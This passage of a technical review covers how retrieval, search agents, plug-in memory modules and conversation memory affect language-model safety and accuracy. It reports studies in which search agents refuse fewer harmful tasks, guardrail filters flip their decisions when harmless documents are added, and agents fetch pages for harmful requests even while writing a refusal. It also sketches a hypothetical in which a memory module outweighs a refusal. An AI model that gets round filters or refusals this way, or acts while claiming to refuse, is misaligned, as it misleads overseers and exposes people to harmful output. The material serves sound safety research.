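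Two human annotators agreed with Claude's sorting on about 85% of a sample of 100 refusals. Most disagreements were over responses that opened like a refusal and then answered the question.

### How far safety judges agree

The three safety classifiers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

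Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ShieldGemma agreed less with each of them, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48.

Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all responses and WildGuard 19.6%. If they had flagged responses independently, they would have agreed about 72% of the time, because both labeled most responses safe. A kappa of 0.66 therefore corresponds to agreement on about 90% of responses. They disagreed on the remaining 10%, which is large compared with the share that either judge flagged.

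The judges disagree partly because their safety policies differ. ShieldGemma covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 16.2% for WildGuard. The overall pattern across the four conditions was similar for all three judges, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate.

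Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on the system's purpose. An and colleagues counted unauthorized legal advice as harmful, but they note that this label may not suit a system built to answer questions about statutes.

### Systems that search for themselves

Agentic systems, also called search agents, decide for themselves when and what to search. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five models with and without this ability. The table shows how often each model refused harmful tasks from SafeArena, which tests misuse of web agents by their users. For the last column, the researchers also told the models to consider ethical and safety concerns before searching and to check the answer afterward.

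| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

All five models refused less often with retrieval. The safety instructions restored most of the lost refusals for three models but did not help Qwen or Mistral. The uncertainty is roughly 6 to 12 percentage points either way, so the small differences between retrieving from Wikipedia and from the web could be due to chance.

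In further tests with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety. Better search neither restored safety nor reduced it further. On 250 harmless prompts, safety scores were about the same with and without web access. Yu and colleagues suspect that instructions to search and summarize lead the model to focus on completing the task instead of judging whether it should do so.

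Larger models also became less safe, but by a smaller amount. With Wikipedia access, the refusal rate of Gemma 3 on the SafeArena tasks fell from 82% to 24% for the version with 1 billion parameters, and from 91% to 70% for the largest version, which has 27 billion.

Yu and colleagues also report more bias with retrieval, but this evidence is harder to interpret. One of their examples is an answer emphasizing women as victims of domestic violence. They describe it as statistically supported but likely to reinforce stereotypes. Some safety policies would allow such an answer, so fewer refusals on these questions do not necessarily mean more harm.

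Letting an agent choose not to search can make harmful answers less likely. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with plain RAG, which always retrieves documents. The table shows the share of harmful answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful instructions.

| Model | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
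| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was no more harmful as an agent than it was without retrieval. Training the agents only to answer ordinary questions correctly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 36.3%, and the model also searched more often and wrote more harmful queries.

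To examine the decision to fetch a page, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfill it. When a model fetched the page, its response was harmful 74.5% of the time, averaged across the models. This figure does not show that fetching caused the harm, because a model willing to help is also more likely to fetch the page.

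Counting only the cases in which a model fetches a page can also hide harm. The total rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(fetch) × P(harm | fetch) + P(no fetch) × P(harm | no fetch)

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, and every response that followed was harmful. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the other requests, using only its learned knowledge. Its harmful response rate across all requests was 67.2%, but counting only the harmful responses that followed a fetch would have given 7.8%.

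An agent can act on a harmful request even when it writes a refusal. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. This matters little when the tool only reads a page, but it would matter more if the tool could send a message or make a payment.

### Training an agent to search safely

The most effective remedy in these studies changes the agent's training. For SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues trained a model on about 79,000 ordinary questions and about 12,000 harmful instructions. They rewarded correct answers to the ordinary questions. For the harmful instructions, they penalized harmful answers and rewarded safe answers more the more useful they were, for example if they explained the legal risks or suggested a safer alternative. They also added a small reward for safe search queries and a small penalty for harmful ones.

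The table compares this method with training for accuracy alone, using Qwen2.5-7B. The first two tests contain mostly direct requests, while WildTeaming uses prompts designed to overcome refusals. The usefulness score runs from 1 to 4 and covers only safe answers.

| Test | Harmful: accuracy training | Harmful: SafeSearch | Usefulness: accuracy training | Usefulness: SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
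| Red-Teaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 2.2% | 2.55 | 2.69 |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 2.24 | 2.65 |
| WildTeaming | 87.3% | 1.9% | 2.88 | 2.16 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 54.9% on TriviaQA and rose from 38.3% to 39.8% on HotpotQA. The share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that led the model to search fell from 68.6% to 4.9%.

Both parts of the safety reward helped. Without the reward for safe queries, harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 0.2% to 5.8%. Without the reward for usefulness, harmful answers stayed rare, at 1.6%, but the usefulness score fell from 2.65 to 1.70 because the model more often refused without offering anything else.

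The method worked less well on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the StrongREJECT requests and 48.9% of the WildTeaming ones. The results for the larger model may also somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The same language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged answers during training and in the final test, so the agent may have learned what that judge accepts. The harmful training examples also came from the same source as the WildTeaming test, although the other two tests used different sources. The ordinary questions were mostly trivia, so they would not show whether the model now refuses innocent questions that sound dangerous.

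Changing when the agent fetches a page has a smaller effect. Nawal and colleagues tested a design in which the model fetches the page in one step and receives the user's request only in the next. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), this lowered the average harmfulness score across eight models from 2.66 to 2.44. That is close to the 2.47 they measured when the software placed the page directly in the input. This modest reduction requires no new training.

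### Filters for documents and answers

Many products use filters, often called guardrails, that check the user's question, the retrieved documents or the answer. Zhan and colleagues tested two simple filters on the agent trained for accuracy. Removing harmful documents lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 35.2%, while blocking harmful queries lowered it to 31.1%. The document filter's small effect fits the Bayes calculation above, in which most harmful answers followed safe documents. A document filter might help more in a store with many detailed instructions for dangerous acts, because documents that contained the answer had a large effect in RAG-Safety-Bench.

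A filter that checks the final answer can catch harmful content whether it came from a retrieved document or from the model's training. But the filter is often a language model too, and retrieved documents can also distract it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such filters on 6,795 harmful questions and about 54,000 responses to them. It compared each filter's decisions with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question, or to the question and response.

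Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the filters' decisions about questions and 8.4% of their decisions about responses. For questions, 72% of the changes turned a correct decision into a wrong one. For responses, the researchers checked 150 changes by hand and found that 64% made the decision worse. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable filter for questions, changing 24% of its decisions, but the most stable of the three Llama Guard versions for responses. A filter that works well at one point in the pipeline may therefore work poorly at another.

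The documents seem to make filters more likely to choose the label "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with harmless questions that sound dangerous, the documents changed about 14% of the filters' decisions about questions, and most of these changes corrected false alarms. The same tendency makes the filters miss harmful questions.

Having the filter reason more reduced the changes to its decisions by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the one model that completed this test. Telling the filter to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several filters, but in four of the five, a larger share of the changes to decisions about questions were for the worse. Giving the filter only the user's question and the final answer is a more direct precaution. This prevents the documents from changing its decision, though the filter can still make its usual errors.

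### Newer commercial models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Tests of commercial models would be the most useful, since many people use commercial products with search.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal and colleagues tested three closed models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models fetched the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of requests for a harmless summary of the same page.

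*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without web search. The questions came from real users, such as whether e-cigarette batteries can explode. Responses gave practical information that could enable harm 4.74% of the time without search and 4.41% with it, and only the Gemini model improved significantly. Search therefore did not make these models noticeably more dangerous in everyday use, but most of the questions were innocent, and other studies found a loss of safety mainly with harmful requests.

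Newer models can still mishandle harmful text in their input. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports how models handled nine harmless tasks when the user supplied harmful text. On average, each text led to harmful output in 3.2 of the nine tasks with GPT-5.2 and 3.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2 for Llama 3. The study did not test retrieval, but a RAG system also places outside text in the input, and GPT-5.2's result suggests that a newer model is not necessarily safer when that text is harmful.

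## Memory modules that plug into a trained model

A plug-in memory module shifts the next-token probabilities of the base model, the trained model it plugs into, without adding text to the input. Unlike with RAG, there is therefore no added text for a document filter to check. Whether the shift helps depends on what the module has learned and how much weight the developers give it.

### A store of contexts and next tokens

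Current modules grew out of kNN-LM, a nearest-neighbor language model from 2019. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers first run a collection of text through the base model. At every position, they save a key, which is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and a value, which is the token that came next. For example, one entry from the sentence "The library closes at 5 p.m." would pair the representation of "The library closes at" with the token "5".

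When the system later writes an answer, it compares the representation of its current text with all the saved keys and finds the k nearest. Each of these neighbors votes for the token that followed it, and nearer neighbors count for more:

p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d/τ) over neighbors followed by y) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all k neighbors)

Here d is a neighbor's distance from the current text, and τ controls how quickly votes shrink with distance. Suppose τ is 1 and the system finds three neighbors. Two are at distance 1 and were followed by "5". The third is at distance 2 and was followed by "6". Their votes are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so "5" gets about 84% of the probability and "6" about 16%. The system then mixes these probabilities with the base model's own.

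The procedure doesn't check whether the saved text is true, or even about the same library. The vote for "6" might come from the next town's website, because "The library closes at" has much the same representation wherever it appears.

The store is also large because it needs an entry for every token. For a collection of about 100 million tokens, the store takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The system has to search it for each token it writes.

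### Replacing the store with a small network

In 2025, overlapping teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and MLP Memory, two modules that imitate the search without keeping the store.

Both teams ran the nearest-neighbor search in advance for positions throughout the training text and saved the resulting probabilities. They excluded each position's own entry, because the search would otherwise find the exact text it started from. They then trained a network to minimize

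loss = β × KL(p_kNN ∥ p_memory) + (1 − β) × (−log p_memory(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the module's probabilities depart from those of the search, and is zero when they match. The other term, from ordinary language-model training, rewards the module for giving a high probability to x, the token that came next. The setting β balances the two terms. Cao and colleagues set it to 0.5, and Wei and colleagues to 0.4.

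Both terms reward agreement with the training text. If that text contains a mistake, a well-trained module will tend to reproduce it.

The two modules take different inputs. MLP Memory, a stack of eight feed-forward layers with about 1 billion parameters, takes the base model's internal representation, so Wei and colleagues trained a separate module for each base model. They report that MLP Memory compresses what would be a 40-terabyte store into 4 gigabytes, and that the system starts to answer 2.5 times sooner than a RAG system that retrieves five documents.

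Memory Decoder is a small transformer that reads the same text as the base model and runs beside it. It works with any model that divides text into the same tokens. Cao and colleagues attached one module of 0.5 billion parameters to Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and it improved every model's predictions of medical, financial and legal text. They also adapted the module to Llama models, which use different tokens, with 10% of the original training.

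Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained much larger modules, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a broad collection of text. The largest module raised the average score of Pythia-410M, a small open model, from 29.9 to 37.3 on 17 tests. Together, the small model and its module slightly outscored a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, which averaged 37.2, with 39% fewer parameters in total.

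Attaching a network trained on relevant text helps, and training it to imitate the search helps more. On a set of biology tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 4.8 alone, 11.3 with an attached network given only ordinary training on biology text, and 20.0 with a memory module of the same size trained on the same data to imitate the search.

The module does not imitate the original search perfectly. Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two for a biology module on 1,024 samples from the training data and found that they agreed on the most likely next token 86.6% of the time. Agreement was 99.5% when the search put all its probability on one token, but 68.5% when it divided the probability among several. The module is therefore a less reliable copy where the stored text supported more than one next token. Agreement could be lower still on text from outside the training data.

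### How mixing corrects errors and creates new ones

At each step, the system combines the two sets of probabilities:

p = (1 − α) × p_base + α × p_memory

The weight α ranges from 0, which turns the module off, to 1, which discards the base model's output. The following hypothetical examples use α = 0.3 and treat each answer as a single token.

| Case | Answer | Base model | Memory | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
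| Memory is right | True | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Memory is right | False | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Memory is outdated | True | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Memory is outdated | False | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

When the memory is right, the true answer's probability is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, which is now higher than the false answer's, so the module corrects an error. When the memory is outdated, the true answer's probability is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.38, which is now lower than the false answer's, so the module causes an error that the base model would not have made.

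The outcome depends on how strongly each side prefers its answer. If the base model puts one answer ahead by a gap of g_base and the memory puts the other ahead by g_memory, the memory wins when

α > g_base / (g_base + g_memory)

When the memory is right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.60, so any weight above about 0.14 corrects the error. When it is outdated, they are 0.20 and 0.70, so any weight above about 0.22 introduces an error. A weight of 0.2 gives the right answer in both cases, but that depends on the numbers chosen here. If the base model had given the true answer a lower probability, or the outdated memory had given the false one a higher probability, there might have been no weight that worked in both cases.

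In practice, a memory module can give a single answer a very high probability. Cao and colleagues use a sentence about the launch of the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 as an example. The base model gave "1906" a probability of 1.57%, the nearest-neighbor search gave it 40.62%, and Memory Decoder gave it 98.65%. With α at 0.3, the combined probability would be about 31%. The module was right, but if it gave an outdated date a similar probability, the base model would find it hard to outweigh.

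The best weight also varies widely between tasks. Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned it separately for each test that had validation data (examples set aside for choosing such settings). On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the best weight was zero for two of the three model sizes. On Natural Questions, it was 1 for the same two sizes, so the answers came entirely from the module.

The median weight given to the memory on knowledge tests was 0.80. At that weight, when the memory gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one, the base model can reverse the ranking only if its gap in favor of the true answer is more than four times as large. Since a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, the false answer will always rank higher if the memory's gap is more than 0.25.

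A chatbot gets a mixture of questions, with no labels to show which weight suits each one. Wei and colleagues suggest adapting the weight to the context or the model's confidence, but leave this to future work. They measured their gains with a weight suited to each task, so a product with one fixed weight might gain less.

### What the hallucination tests measure

The main evidence that these modules reduce hallucination comes from HaluEval. The table shows accuracy for Mistral-7B alone, with ordinary retrieval, and with MLP Memory. Wei and colleagues did not test retrieval on summaries, because that task needs only the source document.

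| HaluEval task | Mistral-7B | With retrieval | With MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 57.18% | 59.06% (+1.88) | 66.86% (+9.68) |
| Question answering | 53.99% | 65.09% (+11.10) | 64.07% (+10.08) |
| Summaries | 50.27% | not tested | 52.41% (+2.14) |

An appendix to the same paper gives MLP Memory's dialogue and question-answering scores the other way round. It lists scores at 12 different weights, and its figures fit the trend on each task, so the mix-up is probably in the main table. If so, the gains are 6.89 points on dialogue and 12.87 on question answering, and the module beats retrieval on both.

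HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations in finished text, so these gains do not show that Mistral wrote fewer hallucinations. Wei and colleagues (2025) nevertheless describe the results as a reduction in hallucinations of up to 10 points.

The 2026 study repeated the test with Pythia models and modules of equal size:

| Size of model and of module | HaluEval: model alone | HaluEval: with module | TruthfulQA: model alone | TruthfulQA: with module |
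|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.7% | 45.1% | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 44.7% | 45.8% | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| 6.9 billion | 40.5% | 44.6% | 28.5% | 27.8% |

HaluEval scores rose at all three model sizes but stayed below 50%, roughly the score expected from random guessing. For each example, the software randomly picked a correct or a hallucinated text, and the model had to reply "Yes" or "No". The models probably scored below chance because a reply with both words, or neither, counted as wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer replies instead of better judgment, and the results do not show that any of these models could recognize hallucinations reliably.

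The Mistral results have a similar weakness. Even with the module, the model scored only 52.41% on summaries, which is barely better than guessing if that test also used equal amounts of correct and hallucinated text.

TruthfulQA tests models on questions about which many people hold false beliefs. The 2026 study used a multiple-choice version and averaged two measures, the share of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability and the share of probability it gives to all the true answers. The chance level depends on how many answers each question lists and how many of them are true. If every question had five answers, two of them true, a model that gave each answer the same probability would score 20% on the first measure and 40% on the second, averaging 30%. Scores near 30% are therefore not strong evidence of knowledge.

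The TruthfulQA scores fell by less than one point at every size, and the modules had weights of only 0.15 to 0.20, so the declines may be due to chance. They could also reflect the modules' training, since a module trained to predict what usually comes next in a broad collection of text should learn popular misconceptions along with facts. MLP Memory, which learned from Wikipedia, slightly raised TruthfulQA scores, from 32.1% to 32.5% for Mistral, but the base models, module designs and scoring also differed.

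Tests in which the model writes its own answers are more informative. On Natural Questions, exact matches rose from 20.6% for Mistral alone to 22.6% with retrieval and 25.2% with MLP Memory. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, retrieval scored higher than the module, with 29.8% against 24.1%, and Mistral alone scored 21.0%. The module thus helped the model give more correct answers on both tests, but the scores do not distinguish confident errors from abstentions.

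An average gain can also hide a loss on the task that matters most to a user, such as answering legal questions. A legal module raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score on LawBench, a set of 20 legal tasks in Chinese, from 26.9 to 30.8, slightly more than retrieval did. But on the benchmark's legal knowledge questions, the model scored 41.4 alone, 37.0 with the module and 72.4 with retrieval.

### Changing the network or leaving it closed

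Not every "memory" module brings in new information. Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, use only the base model's own token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. At each position, their module averages the embeddings of the last two tokens and of the last three. It compares each average with the model's internal state at a few chosen layers and adds it to that state if the two point in a similar direction:

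new state = old state + λ × (sum of similarity × average embedding)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, with negative values set to zero. λ controls the size of the change. After the words "New York", for example, the module would strengthen a signal that combines "New" and "York". This may help the network treat them as one name, but it gives the model no facts about the city. NGM needs no training and has no outside store, so it is not external memory as the term is used here.

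NGM therefore improves scores on factual tests only slightly. Across six models, it raised TruthfulQA scores by 0.2 to 1.4 points and scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, by 0 to 0.3 points. It produced larger gains on programming and difficult science questions. Qu and colleagues caution that their tests do not establish any improvement in safety.

REPLUG takes the opposite approach and treats the model as a black box, which allows it to work with commercial models whose internal states are hidden. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, place each retrieved document in front of the question separately, run the model once per document and average the resulting probabilities:

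p(token) = sum over documents of (weight of document × p(token | document and question))

Documents that match the question more closely get more weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose the town's library page has a weight of 0.6, and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.9 with that page as input. A page about the next town's library has a weight of 0.4, and with that page the model gives "5" a probability of 0.1. The combined probability of "5" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The wrong page lowers the probability of the right answer but cannot change the 0.9 computed from the right page.

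One drawback of this design is that the model never sees two documents together, which should make it harder to answer a question that needs a fact from each. The provider also has to reveal the model's token probabilities. The documents still need to be relevant, since random ones made the predictions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, worse than no documents did. With relevant documents, REPLUG raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex on Natural Questions from 40.6% to 44.7%.

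Unlike Memory Decoder, REPLUG keeps the retrieved documents, so a user can check them. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear when the model relies on these documents and when it relies on what it learned in training. Other plug-ins, such as LLM-Augmenter, check an answer after the model has written it.

### Lost sources and outdated contents

Because Memory Decoder discards the store, it loses the readable record that an older design, PlugLM, keeps. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decouple knowledge from parameters for plug-and-play language modeling* that people cannot easily edit the knowledge held in a network's weights or see which piece of it a prediction used. PlugLM replaces the feed-forward networks in its upper layers with a searchable memory of text passages. Each passage has numerical keys and values for the network to use, but the software also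 keeps the words, so a developer can read what the model retrieved.

The developer can also change the memory without retraining the model. Cheng and colleagues adapted PlugLM to new subjects by adding or replacing passages in its memory. This took about 10 minutes, while further training a conventional model took about 48 hours. However, they built the memory into the network during its original training, so their work does not show how to add a memory to an existing model.

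Memory Decoder and MLP Memory move the stored knowledge back into weights, but in a separate network. Developers can remove a whole module or swap a legal one for a medical one. Correcting the library's closing time is harder than with RAG, where the town would replace one web page. The developers would have to retrain the module or edit its weights, and then check that nothing else had changed.

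The module also can't supply a genuine citation, because a page that the system finds after writing the answer would not show where the prediction came from. To investigate errors, developers could keep the original store and look up which saved contexts resemble the one where the model went wrong. But this would use much of the storage that the module was meant to save, and the closest contexts might still not be the ones that shaped the module's prediction.

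Old contents are a particular risk because one module can serve many base models. Cao and colleagues trained their financial module on news from April to October 2024. If a company attached it to a newer model, that model's training data might include a later merger or change of chief executive that is missing from the module's. The mixture would then combine the model's current predictions with the module's old ones, as in the outdated case above. Since the module gives no dates, the system would have no direct way to determine which predictions were newer.

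A company that upgrades its base model should therefore retest its old modules, especially on facts that have changed since the modules were trained. A module that corrected many of the old model's errors may correct fewer of the new model's and introduce more errors of its own.

### Verbatim recall of training text

Training a module to imitate a search also makes it better at repeating its training text word for word. Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a biology module of 1.7 billion parameters with a conventionally trained model of the same size, using the same data and the same amount of computation for both.

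One probe used descriptions of what enzymes do. The researchers gave each model the original task and the first eight tokens of the training answer, then checked whether it reproduced the next 16 exactly. The conventional model did so in 42.4% of 1,024 examples and the memory module in 49.7%. Another probe hid a four-word phrase in answers about chemical marks on DNA. The conventional model began its continuation with the exact phrase in 22.6% of 1,024 examples and the memory module in 56.5%.

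Much of this text was formulaic, with phrases such as "identifies the enzyme's function" repeated across many answers, so a correct continuation does not always mean the module memorized a particular example. Only 30 endings in the enzyme probe appeared in just one training answer. The memory module reproduced 11 of them and the conventional model reproduced 6. The difference is in the same direction, but the sample is too small to establish how well the module recalls unique text.

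Exact recall can be useful, for example to a lawyer who needs the precise wording of a law. The legal module raised Qwen3-1.7B's score for reciting articles of law from 10.4 to 20.8. But the same ability is dangerous if the training text is private, and Cao and colleagues trained their medical module on hospital notes from more than 46,000 patients. The recall probes used biology data, not patient notes, so they do not establish that the medical module would reveal anything about a patient. They do give developers reason to test for such leaks before releasing a module trained on confidential text.

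Wei and colleagues present the results as evidence of "stronger traceability" to the training data, a claim that is true only in a limited sense. If a module repeats a passage exactly, someone with the training data can find its source by searching, but the user sees only the passage. A paraphrase would be harder to trace, and an invented sentence has no source.

The probes tested the module alone. In normal use, the base model's probabilities would also affect each token and might interrupt a long quotation. The base model would have little effect if the module's weight were near 1, as the researchers chose for some knowledge tests.

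### Could a module weaken refusals?

A memory module might also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is an inference from how the modules work, not a test result. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), models learn whether and when to refuse largely in a late stage of training. A module trained only to imitate a search over ordinary text has not gone through that stage.

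Suppose someone asks how to disable the library's alarm. The base model gives a probability of 0.70 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.20 to one that begins the instructions. A module trained on technical manuals gives them 0.05 and 0.60. With α at 0.3, the refusal still leads, by about 0.51 to 0.32. With α at 0.6, the instructions lead by 0.44 to 0.31. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a high α chosen for accuracy on factual questions could make the model more likely to answer harmful ones.

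Indirect evidence suggests that mixing probabilities can change refusals. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes in predictions from a safety-trained model. Across five pairs of models, it raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.1% to 91.5%. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, mixing only the first three tokens accounted for most of the change. A module without safety training might similarly prevent a refusal by influencing only a few tokens.

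But mixing in a model without safety training does not always reduce refusals. In *ALIGNBEAM*, refusals rose by about 25 to 52 points even with such a model, and safety training added about 25 points more. Much of the effect therefore came from the procedure, which also compares several possible continuations before choosing one.

The studies of memory modules do not establish how these modules affect a model's responses to harmful requests. The 2026 study, for example, used Pythia and Qwen3 Base models, which had not received the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Its benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning and the recognition of hallucinations, but not responses to such requests.

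RETRO, an earlier design that combined a language model with a large text store, avoids part of the problem because its developers built retrieval into the network and trained the model from scratch with it. Any later safety training could therefore include the retrieved text. With a plug-in module, safety training usually happens before the module is attached, so the model has not learned to refuse when the module's predictions are mixed with its own.

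A direct test would give a safety-trained chatbot the same harmful requests at several values of α, starting at zero. It would compare a module trained on harmless text with one whose training text included dangerous instructions, since a module might weaken refusals, supply harmful details, or both. The test would also need harmless questions, because otherwise a system that refused everything would look safe.

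Until someone runs such a test, developers could use the base model alone for the first few tokens of each answer, where refusals usually begin. This precaution is also untested, and the module could still affect the rest of any answer that doesn't begin with a refusal, so a filter on the finished answer would still be useful.

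## Errors in memories that a system writes for itself

Developers fill a trained memory module before they release it, whereas the notes in conversation memory build up while people use the system. A language model writes these notes, so they can be false or unsupported, like any of its answers. But once the system stores a note, it uses that note as evidence for later answers.

### One fact from remark to answer

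Suppose a user types in May that the library is open until 5 on Saturdays. In the extraction step, a language model reads the conversation and writes the note "Library closes at 5 p.m. on Saturdays". The system stores the note with its date and an embedding. In October the user mentions that the library now closes at 3, so the model should find and replace the old note in the update step. When the user asks in November how late they can return a book on Saturday, the retriever returns the updated note and the model answers "3 p.m."

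During extraction, the model can invent a fact, omit one, or miss an update. Suppose the assistant said in May that the library also opens on Sundays, and the user ignored the remark. If the model saves it as a fact, a later answer may send the user to the library when it is closed. If the model saves nothing about the library, the November search finds no note, and the model has to abstain or guess. If the model misses the update, the May note stays in place and the model answers "5 p.m.", which is two hours too late.

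The invented Sunday opening and the missed update both lead to answers that are grounded in the notes, so comparing the answers with the notes would not expose the errors. Finding them requires checking the original conversation or calling the library. An omission is easier to handle, because a search that returns nothing at least gives the model a reason to abstain.

### Scores for each stage

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answer, which does not show where an error began. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built *HaluMem*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, which scores extraction, updating and answering separately. They used language models to help write conversations between an AI assistant and 20 fictional users whose jobs, health, friendships and tastes change over 10 to 20 years. The standard version has 30,073 rounds of dialogue, 3,467 questions and a list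 of 14,948 memories, including 3,122 updates. The conversations also contain 2,648 false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. Eight people checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

Memories that a system writes for itself can be wrong or outdated, like documents in a retrieval library. In one example, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies with the names Linda and Joseph, and the system still stores Mark. In another, the user's health has worsened to "Poor", but the stored note still lists it as "Good".

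The table shows the main results for the standard version as percentages. "Facts saved" is the share of listed facts that the system extracted. "Accuracy of notes" is an average in which each note scores 1, 0.5 or 0. GPT-4o did the scoring and also wrote the answers for every system.

| System | Facts saved | Accuracy of notes | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
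| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 74.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 24.5 | 0.26 | 75.2 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 0.55 | 94.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 0.42 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 1.15 | 82.5 | 22.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 0.42 | 52.3 | 21.9 |

Accuracy was below 62% for all five systems whose notes Chen and colleagues could inspect. Some notes earned half credit, so the shortfall from 100% is not the share of notes that were invented. The low scores came mainly from notes that matched no fact on the list. For MemOS, 45,190 of 71,793 notes matched a listed fact, and these averaged 86% accuracy. Given the system's overall accuracy, the other 26,603 must have averaged only about 14%.

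Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates. Yet the rate of wrong updates never exceeded 1.15%, which looks reassuring until one considers the denominator. It counts every update that a system should have made, so a system that never updates anything has an error rate of zero. Counting only the updates that a system attempted gives a different result:

error rate when updating = wrong / (correct + wrong)

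When Memobase updated a fact, it made an error 9.6% of the time (0.55/(5.20 + 0.55)), compared with 0.7% for MemOS (0.42/(62.11 + 0.42)). Memobase's rate is about 14 times as high, although the two systems' error figures in the table, 0.55 and 0.42, are almost equal.

Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to extraction, since a system can't revise a fact it never saved. But some may be search failures, because the test checked only the ten notes ranked most relevant and could miss a correct note that ranked eleventh.

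Between 15.2% and 30.0% of the final answers were wrong or fabricated, and another 17.6% to 34.7% were missing because the system lacked the memory. MemOS was the most accurate, at 67.2%. All the systems did relatively well on questions about things the user had never mentioned and on questions with a false premise. They did worse when an answer combined several facts or depended on the latest version of a fact.

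In a longer version of the test, unrelated questions and answers extended each user's history to about a million tokens. Mem0 saved only 3.2% of the listed facts in this version. MemOS saved 81.9%, more than in the standard version, but it wrote almost 100,000 notes, and their accuracy fell to 43.8%. It also ignored only 28.9% of the assistant's false statements, down from 44.9%. Memobase ignored 80.8% of the false statements in the standard version, probably in part because it saved so little overall.

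Six of the nine authors work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, and seven helped write the paper that introduced it. MemOS ranked first at saving facts, updating them and answering questions, but not at keeping accurate notes or ignoring false statements. The data and code are public, so an outside team could check the ranking. The authors' interest in MemOS is less of a reason to doubt that memory systems miss many updates, because MemOS itself missed more than a third.

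### From an altered note to a wrong answer

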